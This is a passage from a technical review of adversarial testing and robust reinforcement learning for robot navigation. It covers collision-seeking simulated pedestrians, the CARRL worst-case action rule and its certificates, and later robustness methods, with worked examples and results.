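After 2,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs, a robot that could not see what was in the cells next to it collided with the learning adversary in 86% of episodes, with the three-cell patrol in 40% and with the five-cell patrol in 20%. When the robot could see those cells, the rates fell to about 40%, 7% and zero. The learning adversary still caused more collisions than the patrols, but the 86% rate was mostly due to the robot's inability to see adjacent cells.

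Even the 40% is hard to compare with the other experiments, because the robot was not frozen. It and the adversary both began untrained and learned at the same time. The figure also understates the damage. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues analysed the behaviour of the robot that could see with a *probabilistic model checker*, a program that computes exact probabilities from a model of the system. Against the learning adversary, the robot's computed probability of ever reaching the goal was zero. In many of the episodes without a collision, the robot had apparently run out of time.

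*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2023) trained a pedestrian to be hit as hard as possible by an automated vehicle. The pedestrian moves at 2 metres per second and controls only its heading, which it adjusts every twentieth of a second. The vehicle approaches at 7 metres per second, can't steer, and brakes only when the pedestrian is in the roadway and less than 10 metres away.

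The pedestrian earns points for getting closer to the car and loses points for moving away. The main reward comes at impact and is proportional to the change in the pedestrian's momentum, which Chen and colleagues use as a measure of how lethal the collision is. They compared this reward with a fixed 3,000 points for any collision. They also compared it with a *social force model*, which moves a pedestrian by adding up forces of attraction and repulsion, here including an attraction to the car. The average momentum change was 474 kg·m/s with the momentum reward, 286 with the fixed reward and 376 with the social force model.

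Both learned pedestrians stayed on the pavement, where the car ignores them, until the car was too close to stop. The one rewarded for momentum then turned to meet the car head-on.

The pedestrians learned to exploit an obvious weakness in the car's rule without being told about it. But this too is a toy world. At 7 metres per second the car needs several metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out just in front of it, whatever its braking rule. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a clear winner partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. A collision with a trained adversary is evidence of a flaw in the robot only if a better robot could have avoided it.

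For a master's thesis, *Suicidal Pedestrian*, Yuhang Yang trained a collision-seeking pedestrian in CARLA, a more realistic and widely used driving simulator, and found that the pedestrian exposed errors in two state-of-the-art driving algorithms.

### Would a person do that?

The scripted pedestrian at λ = −1 would have missed most of these weaknesses. It heads for the robot's projected position from the start, so it would never wait on the pavement for a car to come within range or stand in a corner on the far side of a road. Training an adversary doesn't require a theory of how the robot fails. If the adversary succeeds, the robot is at least that easy to exploit, but a failure is much weaker evidence of robustness because the next adversary may search better.

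Nothing keeps a learned adversary's behaviour close to a human's. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) argues that pedestrians built to collide behave in exaggerated ways, and that a car tuned on them will be too timid around real people.

Wang and colleagues tested this at a simulated zebra crossing, using a pedestrian model that reproduces human perception, decisions and movement. The simulated pedestrians do not try to collide with the car. The researchers drew 100 individuals from the model and searched for the arrival time that led to the narrowest escape for each one, measured by the time between one party passing the crossing point and the other passing it. They counted less than 1.5 seconds as unsafe. Eight of the 100 individuals produced an unsafe case. Ordinary human variation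 was enough to produce unsafe encounters, though only with some people and only some of the time.

Next, they made three versions of the car by tuning the distance at which it makes an emergency stop. One was tuned on the eight risky cases, one on eight random human-like cases and one on eight encounters with a rule-based adversarial jaywalker who dashes out, freezes in mid-road or turns back. They tested each version on the 100 human-like cases.

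| Car tuned on | Mean time gap | Smallest time gap | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Adversarial jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker made the car safe, but it braked suddenly more than twice as often as the car tuned on risky human-like cases and lost five times as much time. The comparison somewhat favours the human-like cases, because the test set came from the same model as they did and included the eight used for tuning. The jaywalker is also rule-based, so the result concerns exaggerated behaviour in general and not what a learned adversary would do. The car had only one adjustable setting, so tuning it for a strange pedestrian meant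 braking earlier for everyone.

Simulated pedestrians can behave unrealistically even when they aren't hostile. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), CARLA's default walker, which has no hostile aim, was in a collision in 23.3% of runs, compared with 7.5% for a more human-like model. Both rates are higher than in the real world. Before blaming the robot for a collision, it is worth checking how often the same simulator produces collisions with non-hostile pedestrians.

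Some weaknesses found in simulation also appear on a real road. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a closed-road trial of a generated scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly emerges from behind an obstruction. The automated vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs, even though the researchers had limited its speed for safety. The scenario is realistic, since people do step out from behind parked vans.

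The most direct way to get realism is to learn from real encounters. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated pedestrians and drivers on 336 dangerous encounters filmed at real intersections, then let them continue learning in CARLA. This produced 198,157 simulated encounters, and people in a Turing test could not tell the generated evasive manoeuvres from real ones. But these pedestrians learned to get out of the way. Pu and colleagues rejected a reward that sets pedestrian and driver against each other, on the grounds that both want to avoid a collision.

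That is sensible for ordinary traffic, but it provides no standard of realism for collision-seeking pedestrians, because the people in those 336 encounters were trying not to be hit. Footage of people trying to hit a robot is much harder to find, so the tester has to judge the realism of each discovered attack individually. Few people will ever lie contorted in front of a running robot, but many stand around on corners, and that was enough to stop the robot in Lim and Soh's experiment.

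## How does a robot choose an action when it distrusts what it sees?

CARRL defends against false positions, such as the misreported position of the pedestrian on the plaza. It changes only how the robot picks an action from the trained network's output. The robot works out how badly each action could turn out if the reported position is wrong, then takes the action whose worst outcome is best, rather than the one with the highest Q-value at the reported position.

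### Where the pedestrian might really be

Suppose noise or an attacker can shift the pedestrian's reported position by up to 20 centimetres along each axis. The robot can't tell which way the position shifted, but the true position must lie within a 40-centimetre-wide square centred on the reported one.

The largest shift the attacker can make is the *attack radius*, ε_adv, and the error the robot allows for is the *robustness radius*, ε_rob. The designer has to choose ε_rob, often without knowing ε_adv. Everett and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that the two are equal. The guarantees would also hold if ε_rob were larger than ε_adv, but not if it were smaller, because the real pedestrian might then be outside the square.

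If ŝ is the observation, the general definition of the region is

B(ŝ) = all states s for which ‖(s − ŝ) / ε_rob‖_p ≤ 1

The division is component by component, and ‖·‖_p is a *norm*, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The region's shape depends on p. It is round when p = 2, while p = ∞ gives the square because only the largest component counts.

ε_rob is itself a list, with one entry for each number in the observation. Earlier methods for checking neural networks mostly dealt with images, where every pixel has the same scale and a single number is enough. A robot's observation mixes metres with metres per second, and some of its entries, such as the robot's own goal, are not in doubt at all. An entry of zero tells the robot to take that number as exact. In the pedestrian experiments, every entry is zero except the two for the pedestrian's x and y position, so the robot trusts the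 reported velocity completely.

A sensor's data sheet can supply the non-zero entries. If the measurement error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no finite region covers every possible error, but Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε_rob = 2σ for 95% confidence. The 95% applies to each coordinate separately, so if the errors in x and y are independent, both fall within 2σ about 91% of the time.

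### The best worst case

For each action a, the value in the worst possible case is

Q_min(ŝ, a) = min Q(s, a), over all s in B(ŝ)

and the robot takes the action with the highest Q_min. This is a *max-min* rule. The worst position usually differs from one action to the next. For a left turn it may be the left edge of the square, and for a right turn the right edge.

The minimum is hard to compute. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Each Q-value is therefore a surface made of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a unit switches on or off. The network in the pedestrian experiments has 128 hidden units, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of on and off. Finding the exact minimum for such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

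With only two uncertain coordinates, the robot could instead try a fine grid of positions and take the lowest Q-value it finds. Everett and colleagues do this to plot the range of possible Q-values. But the true minimum may lie between grid points, so a grid can't guarantee finding it, and the number of points grows very quickly as more inputs become uncertain.

### Replacing each bend with two lines

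CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum. Everett and colleagues adapted the calculation from Fast-Lin, a method for checking how sensitive image classifiers are to small changes.

The calculation starts with the range of each input, such as the reported x position plus or minus ε_rob. From these ranges, it works out the lowest and highest sum, l and u, that each unit in the first layer could receive. If both are positive, the unit is certainly on and passes its sum through unchanged. If both are negative, it is certainly off and outputs 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and two parallel lines enclose its possible outputs:

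lower line: u / (u − l) · z

upper line: u / (u − l) · (z − l)

where z is the sum the unit receives. For a unit whose sum could be anywhere between −1 and 3, both lines have a slope of 0.75.

| Sum received | Lower line | True output | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

At a sum of −1, the lower line allows an output of −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This slack comes from using straight lines as bounds, and it grows with the range. If the sum could be anywhere between −2 and 6, the lower line would reach −1.5. The loose ranges from one layer feed into the next, so the slack builds up through the network. A larger ε_rob therefore makes the robot more cautious both because the region contains worse positions and because the bound is further below the true worst case.

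### The bound as a formula

With lines in place of all the bends, the lower bound on an action's Q-value is a linear function of the observation. It has the form A · s + Γ, where Γ is a constant and the list A gives the *sensitivity* of the bound to each input. The lowest value of a linear function over the region has an exact formula, so the robot doesn't have to search for it:

Q_low(ŝ, a) = A · ŝ + Γ − ‖ε_rob ⊙ A‖_q

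The symbol ⊙ means multiplying component by component, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The last term is the *dual norm* of the sensitivities after scaling by ε_rob. For the square, p is infinite and q is 1, so the term is the uncertainty in x times the absolute value of the x sensitivity, plus the same product for y. Each action has its own A and Γ.

Suppose the robot on the plaza is choosing between going straight, with a Q-value of 0.80, and a detour, with a Q-value of 0.70. Let x run along the robot's path and y across it. The Q-value of going straight has a sensitivity of 0.05 per metre in x and 0.8 per metre in y. The y sensitivity is high because a small sideways error determines whether the robot hits the pedestrian. The detour's sensitivities are 0.05 and 0.2. For simplicity, assume that no unit is undecided and that the sensitivities stay the same as ε_rob grows.

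| ε_rob | Bound for going straight | Bound for the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Straight |
| 0.10 m | 0.715 | 0.675 | Straight |
| 0.20 m | 0.63 | 0.65 | Detour |

The bound for going straight falls by 0.85 for every metre of ε_rob, while the detour's falls by 0.25. Going straight starts with a bound 0.10 higher, but this lead shrinks by 0.60 per metre, so the robot switches to the detour at an ε_rob of about 0.17 metres.

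If x were the only uncertain quantity, both bounds would fall at the same rate and the robot would go straight no matter how large the uncertainty was. The robot switches actions only when the uncertain quantity affects one action more than the other.

### What Everett and colleagues prove

Their first claim, about bad actions, implies that the exact max-min rule never goes straight if going straight is worth 0.1 or less for at least one possible position of the pedestrian and the detour is worth more than 0.1 for all of them. An ordinary deep Q-network might go straight, because an attacker can pick a report that makes that action look best.

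This claim is about the exact minimum, which CARRL only approximates. A second result shows that CARRL still makes the same choice as the exact rule if Q_low is a strictly increasing function of Q_min, because both then put the actions in the same order. This condition holds when no unit is undecided, which is easy to check, because the bound is then exact. If some units are undecided, the slack may be greater for one action than for another, which could change the choice.

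The third claim is the *certificate*, a limit on how much the robot loses by not knowing the true state s:

0 ≤ Q(s, a_best) − Q(s, a_CARRL) ≤ max Q_high(ŝ, a) − Q_low(ŝ, a_CARRL)

Here a_best is the best action in the true state, a_CARRL is the chosen action, and Q_high is an upper bound computed in the same way as Q_low. The maximum is over all actions. The proof is that, since the true state lies in the region, the best action can't be worth more than the highest upper bound, and the chosen action can't be worth less than its own lower bound.

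In the example, when ε_rob is 0.20 metres, the robot takes the detour, which has a lower bound of 0.65. Going straight has the highest upper bound, 0.97. The certificate is the difference, 0.32, so the detour is at most 0.32 worse than the best action, wherever in the square the pedestrian is. That is about a quarter of the reward range, which runs from −0.25 to 1. When ε_rob is 0.10 metres, the certificate is 0.17.

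This kind of certificate limits how much worse the robot's chosen action can be than the best available one. It does not rule out a collision, because even the best action may be poor. It also assumes that the learned Q-values are right. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real training doesn't achieve this, and suggest widening the bounds by α if the network's values are known to be within α of the true ones. That adds 2α to the certificate but never changes the robot's choice, because every action's lower bound falls by the same amount. In practice nobody knows α, and it may be large when a pedestrian behaves unlike those in training.

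The certificate also covers only one decision at a time. Q(s, a) is the value of an action followed by the best possible actions, but a robot whose sensors are still wrong a second later may not take those actions.

### Fewer collisions, up to a point

Everett and colleagues tested the rule in their two-agent simulation, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -0.25 for a collision. The pedestrian in these tests walked straight to its own goal. They averaged each result over 100 trials with five random seeds.

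Ideally, an attacker would report the position that makes the robot take the action that is worst in the true state. Finding that position is slow, and it may not exist within the attack radius. The researchers therefore used a quick approximation. It calculates once, for each coordinate, which direction makes the worst action look more attractive to the robot, then shifts the reported coordinate by the full ε_adv in that direction. They also tested random noise drawn evenly from a range around the true position.

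With ε_rob at zero, CARRL is an ordinary deep Q-network, and both attacks and noise sharply increased collisions and reduced reward. Raising ε_rob reduced collisions for all sizes of attack and noise. Reward also rose until ε_rob reached about 0.1, with the greatest gain under the largest errors, but dropped significantly above about 0.2. In a separate run with accurate observations and ε_rob at 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

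This is *over-conservatism*, and counting collisions doesn't reveal it. A robot that always runs away never collides and earns a reward of 0 in every run. Ignoring discounting, a robot that reaches its goal in 20% of runs and collides in the rest also averages 0, so any robot that does better than that earns more than the one that flees.

The loose bounds explain part of the fall in reward. Everett and colleagues suggest that very cautious moves also contribute, because at high settings they can take the robot into situations far from those in its training, where its Q-values are unreliable. The defence assumes that these values are correct.

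The best ε_rob under attack closely followed the size of the attack. It followed the size of random noise less closely, because the attack always uses the full radius while most noise falls well inside it. Two other tasks showed a similar pattern. In cartpole, where a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, an attack of size 0.075 cut the ordinary network's average from 200 steps to 105, and an ε_rob of 0.1 restored it to 200. In the video game Pong, the attack moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. The agent could use the exact rule because there were few enough possible positions to check one by one. Its score peaked when ε_rob was about equal to the size of the attack.

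A rough estimate of how wrong the sensors can be gives the designer a good starting point for ε_rob. Without that estimate, the designer has to balance the risk of collisions against the risk that the robot never reaches its goal.

### Would something simpler or more exact do better?

The extra computation is small. Choosing an action took an average of 1.85 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary network. A robot that decides ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each decision.

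More computation can also tighten the bound. CARRL bounds each undecided unit with one lower and one upper line, whereas a full *linear program* also uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. Everett and colleagues compared the two methods over 60 runs. For ε_rob below 0.1, they chose the same action in more than 99% of time steps. They agreed less often at larger values, as CARRL's bounds became looser. In one example with a large ε_rob, sampling positions gave a lowest value of 0.3 for the sharpest right turn, while CARRL's bound was 0.16.

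CARRL's extra caution helped slightly when ε_rob was too small for the attack and hurt slightly when it was too large. The robot loses little by using the fast bound at the settings where the defence works best.

A much simpler idea is to increase the pedestrian's radius, which is already one of the network's inputs, until the enlarged pedestrian covers the whole region of possible positions, and then use the ordinary rule. Everett and colleagues checked this for two reported positions, one near the robot and one farther away. In both cases, the Q-values with an enlarged pedestrian were even lower than CARRL's guaranteed lower bounds, which are already pessimistic.

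One reason is that an enlarged pedestrian fills the entire region, whereas the real one occupies only part of it and leaves the rest free. The Q-values also reflect how pedestrians of a given size and speed tend to move, and a false radius distorts that information. But this comparison is weak evidence against enlarging the pedestrian. It covers only two snapshots and two of the eleven actions, and it compares values instead of collisions or arrivals. Lowering the value of every action doesn't necessarily change which action has the highest value.

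### Stronger attacks and longer horizons

CARRL was an early method. Its first version appeared in 2019, and both attacks and defences have since moved on. (The acronym has also acquired a second meaning. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) uses it for a different method, criticality-aware training for self-driving cars, which reached a 61.33% success rate under the largest perturbation in its tests.)

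The attack in the CARRL experiments targets only the current decision. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can use reinforcement learning against a frozen robot policy to find the false observations that do the most damage over a whole run. These attacks were much stronger than earlier ones. A hostile pedestrian can be trained against a frozen robot in the same way, except that the pedestrian learns movements instead of false observations. CARRL's certificate for a single decision doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the false observation, but CARRL's measured collision rates do, and they could be worse against a learned attacker.

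To defend against such attacks, Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the robot and training the attacker. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) explain what this adds with the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. A robot that sees clearly should take the short bridge, but in fog it should take the wide one, even if it can see well enough to find either bridge when it chooses.

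CARRL can miss this because its Q-values come from training with accurate observations. They give the value of crossing the narrow bridge for a robot that observes accurately all the way across. Taking the worst case over the robot's current position doesn't correct that.

Alternating training addresses the problem but roughly doubles the practice required. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra practice by using the fact that the attacker's gain is the robot's loss. Once the robot has estimated its own values under attack, reversing their sign gives the attacker's values, so the attacker needs no training of its own.

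### Certificates for a whole run

Certificates now also cover the total reward of a run, not just single decisions. The main technique, *policy smoothing*, adds random noise to every observation before the robot acts on it. If the robot does well despite a lot of noise, a small additional error by an attacker can't lower its reward much.

To turn this into a guarantee, a tester runs the noisy robot thousands of times without an attacker and estimates the probability p that it earns at least some chosen reward. Under attack, that probability is still at least

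Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, τ is the attacker's total budget, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For instance, if p is 95% and both σ and τ are 0.4, the robot still earns the chosen reward at least 74% of the time. If the budget doubles to 0.8, the guarantee drops to 36%.

This budget covers the whole run. An attacker who shifts the observation by 0.04 at each of 100 steps uses up a budget of 0.4, because the total is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The attacker in the CARRL experiments could use the full radius at every step, so the two attack sizes are not comparable.

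The added noise makes the robot perform worse, so a strong guarantee tends to come with a low reward. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) reduce this loss of reward by making the guarantee part of the training goal. Their method, CAMP, widens the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions under noise, so an attacker needs a larger error to reverse their order. Adding this goal directly to ordinary Q-learning made the Q-values too high, so the researchers train a second network in the usual way and have the main one imitate its choices.

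CAMP's largest gain was in a version of cartpole where the controller sees the last five frames. It doubled the average reward the researchers could guarantee there, compared with standard training on noisy observations. The guarantees also improved clearly in a highway-driving simulation and more modestly in Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most of the tasks.

An average can hide a few disastrous runs, so Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises variation:

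(1/β) · log E[exp(β · X)]

where X is the total reward, E is the average over runs, and β is negative for someone who dislikes risk. With β at −1, a robot that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5. One that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has the same average but scores only 0.38. The derivation assumes that the attacker tampers only with the first observation, as earlier work on smoothing had done.

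Li and colleagues also varied β during training. Policies trained with some aversion to risk generally had better guarantees than neutral ones, even when the guarantee concerned the plain average. But more aversion didn't always help. In a simulated moon landing, the guarantees improved as β fell to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

A simpler task, deciding when to repair a machine that is wearing out, suggests why. A cautious policy repairs the machine early, so a small error in the reported wear is less likely to change its decision. An overcautious policy makes unnecessary repairs. CARRL showed the same trade-off when ε_rob was too large, although here the caution comes from training.

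### Several robots at once

False observations can do more damage when several robots share a space, because one robot's mistake blocks the others. Defended teams also tend to become robust only to the attacks they trained on. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the team against an attacker that learns alongside it. One part of the attacker chooses which wrong actions to provoke, with a bonus for varying its choices, and the other looks for false observations that provoke them. In tests on the strategy game StarCraft II and on simulated driving, the teams withstood several kinds of false observation, outperformed earlier methods, and still did well when not under attack.

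*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies a task closer to robots on a plaza. Four robots share an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles, and each has to reach its own goal while seeing only the five-by-five area around it. All four use the same network. Without an attack, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals. In the worst of 21 attack settings, 2.5% did. Ahmed then trained the network on false observations and added a term that rewards a larger certified radius. This raised the worst-case figure to 77.5% and kept the success rate without an attack at about 95%.

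The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attack. Only 2.5% of undefended robots reached their goals under a single-step attack of size 0.20. Under a multi-step attack of the same size, with five random starts, 72.5% of undefended robots did, compared with 82.5% of defended ones. A multi-step attack should normally do more damage than a single-step one, so neither is likely to be the worst case, and Ahmed doesn't claim that either is.

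Ahmed also tried adding the certified-radius term after training, by having a new network learn from the finished one. This produced the largest certified radius of any version, 0.207 compared with 0.141 for the successful one, but only 57.5% of these robots reached their goals without an attack. The new network had learned only from situations that the old one encountered, and its small deviations soon led it into situations it hadn't learned from. The certified radius measures only how hard it is to change a robot's action, so a robot can have a large radius and still choose the wrong action.

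## Does distrust of observations reduce collisions with a pedestrian who seeks them?

Distrust of observations reduced collisions in an experiment by Everett and colleagues, though the gain in reward was smaller than the drop in collisions might suggest. They ran CARRL against the pedestrian controlled by λ, whose position the robot measured perfectly. The test is a short addition to a paper about false observations. They acknowledge that CARRL doesn't explicitly consider hostile behaviour, and they treat a second agent's hostility as mostly outside the scope of their work.

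The result is a little surprising, because the sensors are accurate and the robot has no false positions to guard against. The reasoning behind the test was that a robot allowing for the pedestrian being closer than they appear will steer wider, so a pedestrian who charges starts from farther away and may not reach it.

### One charge or two

Suppose the robot is driving east across the plaza at 1 metre per second, and a pedestrian is walking west at the same speed on a parallel line 1 metre to the north. The two touch when their centres are 60 centimetres apart, so they should pass with 40 centimetres to spare. An ordinary deep Q-network might well drive straight on.

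One second before the robot and the pedestrian draw level, the pedestrian is randomly assigned to pursue the robot and cuts across towards its projected position. If the robot holds its course, they collide 0.9 seconds later.

Suppose the defence is on and the robot has swung out early, so that the two lines are 2 metres apart. The same one-second charge now leaves the centres 1.4 metres apart. If the next draw sends the pedestrian back towards their own goal, they pass the robot with 40 centimetres to spare. If it is pursuit again, they collide about 0.6 seconds later unless the robot turns away.

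With the extra metre, the pedestrian needs two charges in a row instead of one to cause a collision. This cuts the chance of a collision in this encounter from 30% to 9% at λ = −0.3, and from 60% to 36% at λ = −0.6. At λ = −1 the pedestrian never breaks off, so the extra metre only delays the collision. The robot can still drive directly away, which stops a pursuer of equal speed from gaining on it, but it may then never reach the doorway.

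The metre is invented, and ε_rob affects distance only indirectly, by changing which action has the best bound. Everett and colleagues plotted the robot's path around a neutral pedestrian at several values of ε_rob, again with perfect observations, and the robot kept farther away as ε_rob rose.

That supports the first half of their explanation. The second half is that keeping its distance helps the robot avoid the pursuer. They report collisions and reward, but not how far the robot stayed from hostile pedestrians. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

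### The experiment and its results

The robot used the deep Q-network described earlier, which was trained without hostile pedestrians. Its actions only changed its heading, so it couldn't brake to let the pedestrian pass. Everett and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to negative values and tested a range of ε_rob values against each pedestrian, using 100 test cases with five random seeds. They published the results as curves.

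Collisions became more frequent as λ became more negative, and raising ε_rob reduced them. Reward also improved at some positive values of ε_rob, but less than it had against false positions. The ε_rob that gave the highest reward was above zero for every hostile pedestrian and tended to be larger for more hostile ones. Too large a value again made the robot over-cautious. The defence made little difference when the pedestrian was cooperative.

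The drop in collisions is the firmest of these findings, because it occurred when ε_rob was raised against pedestrians of different strengths. The finding about the best ε_rob is weaker, because zero is only one of the values tried and another could perform best by chance in noisy data. Everett and colleagues describe only "some" correlation between the best ε_rob and λ.

The data are probably quite noisy. If there were 100 encounters per setting in total, a true collision rate of 30% would usually produce a measured rate between 21% and 39%. Comparisons between settings are more precise if every setting used the same starting positions. But the seeds varied only the starting positions, goals and sizes of the two agents, and the paper describes a single trained network. Lim and Soh's robots differed only in their random seeds, yet adversaries did much more damage to some than to others, so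 a second CARRL robot might have given noticeably different curves.

Choosing ε_rob is also difficult in practice. A sensor's data sheet doesn't help, because the observations are accurate and the useful value depends on how hostile the pedestrian is.

### Where the avoided collisions went

A collision that doesn't happen can become an arrival, or it can become a run in which the robot wanders about until time is up. The reward treats these very differently. Ignoring discounting, the average reward is

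(share of runs that reach the goal) − 0.25 × (share of runs that collide)

Suppose that without the defence, half of 100 runs reach the goal and half end in a collision. These are three invented results of switching it on, all with the same drop in collisions:

| | Reached goal | Collided | Timed out | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Avoided collisions become arrivals | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.625 |
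| Avoided collisions become timeouts | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.425 |
| Ten former arrivals also time out | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.325 |

The small improvement in reward that Everett and colleagues found would fit the middle of this range, where the robot escapes many pursuers but often fails to reach its goal. It would also fit a modest drop in collisions if the robot reached its goal after nearly every escape. Their text doesn't report arrivals separately, so it doesn't show which happened.

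The reward also determines which ε_rob counts as best. Turning a collision into a timeout gains 0.25, while turning an arrival into a timeout loses 1, so the robot has to avoid four collisions to make up for one lost arrival. A delivery company might accept that ratio for bumps at walking pace. The designer of a heavier robot would probably want a larger penalty for collisions, which would probably make the best ε_rob larger too.

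### Missing opponents and missing comparisons

This test did not compare CARRL with any competing method. The obvious alternative is to enlarge the pedestrian's radius in the robot's input, which Everett and colleagues compared with CARRL only through Q-values in two snapshots. The missing comparison matters more here than it does for false positions. If distance protects the robot from a pursuer, any method that makes the robot keep its distance should help, and the experiment can't show whether CARRL's worst-case calculation adds anything.

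The pedestrian also follows a fixed script. One trained against CARRL might learn which side a defended robot swings to and approach from there. It might also learn to keep a cautious robot away from the doorway by standing near it, without colliding. Nobody has tested this on CARRL, but in the grid world of Nouwou Mindom and colleagues, a learning adversary caused far more collisions than scripted patrols did. Keeping a distance doesn't help against an adversary like Lim and Soh's, which stopped the robot from across a road.

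A robot facing one pedestrian on an empty plane always has somewhere to swerve, but in a crowd, moving away from one person can mean moving towards another. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that several pedestrians can together block every escape route even if the robot could avoid each of them alone. In its tests, simulated pedestrians walked between random goals without trying to avoid or hit the robot. With the most successful method, the robot reached its goal in about 95% of runs with five pedestrians and 82% with fifteen.

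*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) simulates something closer to a hostile crowd. The robot has a top speed of 0.6 metres per second and must get past five agents that normally move at 0.9. When an agent comes within the robot's sensing range, an adversary can briefly push it towards the robot. One of the defences compared assumes a maximum size for such disturbances. When the assumed maximum was small, the robot wasn't safe enough, and when it was large, the robot made too little progress. The trade-off is much the same as with ε_rob, but the assumption concerns movement instead of measurement. Unlike the CARRL experiment, the paper reports the share of runs without a collision separately from the share in which the robot crossed the finish line.

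They also ran a test with real machines, in which a four-legged robot walked between waypoints while a small drone turned towards it at random moments. In one such turn, a robot with a standard safety filter collided with the drone, while one with their filter avoided it. Everett and colleagues tested CARRL against hostile pedestrians only in simulation.

### Later tests of keeping a distance

No later published study appears to test CARRL, or any similar defence against false observations, on a pedestrian who tries to hit the robot. The closest is a study of pedestrians who are merely unpredictable.

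In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a learned policy whose reward penalises the robot for coming within a set distance of anyone. The robot moved among ORCA pedestrians with varying amounts of random motion. It often collided when the distance was set to zero and often ran out of time when it was set above 10 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, it did well among fairly predictable pedestrians but worse among erratic ones.

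They then let the distance depend on the pedestrian. A separate network uses each person's recent movements to estimate how far they depart from ORCA, on a scale from 0 (perfectly predictable) to 1 (entirely random). The distance grows from 20 centimetres at 0 to 1.2 metres at 1. This robot did best at every level of randomness, but it also had the advantage of training among erratic pedestrians, which the standard robots with fixed distances did not.

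A second test, with up to 20 pedestrians following three different kinds of policy, added the changes one at a time:

| Robot | Reached goal | Timed out | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| Trained among erratic pedestrians | 85% | 2% | 13% |
| Also given the unpredictability estimate | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Also given the variable distance | 87% | 2% | 11% |

Between the first row and the last, collisions fell by 15 percentage points and arrivals rose by 13, so most of the avoided collisions became arrivals and caution did little harm. Most of the improvement came from training among erratic pedestrians. The final robot did only two points better than that simpler version on each measure, a difference that could easily be chance in 100 scenarios. The total number of collisions, which can include several from one run, fell more clearly, from 39 to 28.

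This makes a distance that varies from person to person look more promising than a fixed one. CARRL with a single ε_rob applies the same distrust to observations of every pedestrian. A pursuer might score as unpredictable, since the estimator gave high scores to pedestrians who walked straight through a group without avoiding anyone. But none of the pedestrians in these tests was trying to cause a collision, and Pohland and colleagues note that keeping a distance works less well in tight spaces. In their small trial with a physical robot, the robot gave more room to people who stood still or stopped. The trial didn't include more haphazard movement, because the robot's camera had a narrow view and its image processing was slow.

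Work outside navigation gives some support to the broader idea that preparing a robot for the wrong state can also prepare it for unexpected dynamics. In *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) reason that any change in the transition model ultimately changes the next state. During training, their method therefore values each action as if the robot will end up in the worst state near the one it reached. CARRL makes a similar calculation, but only when it chooses an action.

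Kuang and colleagues trained simulated robots this way and then changed their mass or the friction. The robots coped better than ordinarily trained ones and, in most tasks, better than robots trained by Tessler and colleagues' method, in which an adversary occasionally takes control. As with CARRL, too large a radius made performance worse. But mass and friction don't respond to what the robot does, unlike a pursuer who changes course to follow it.

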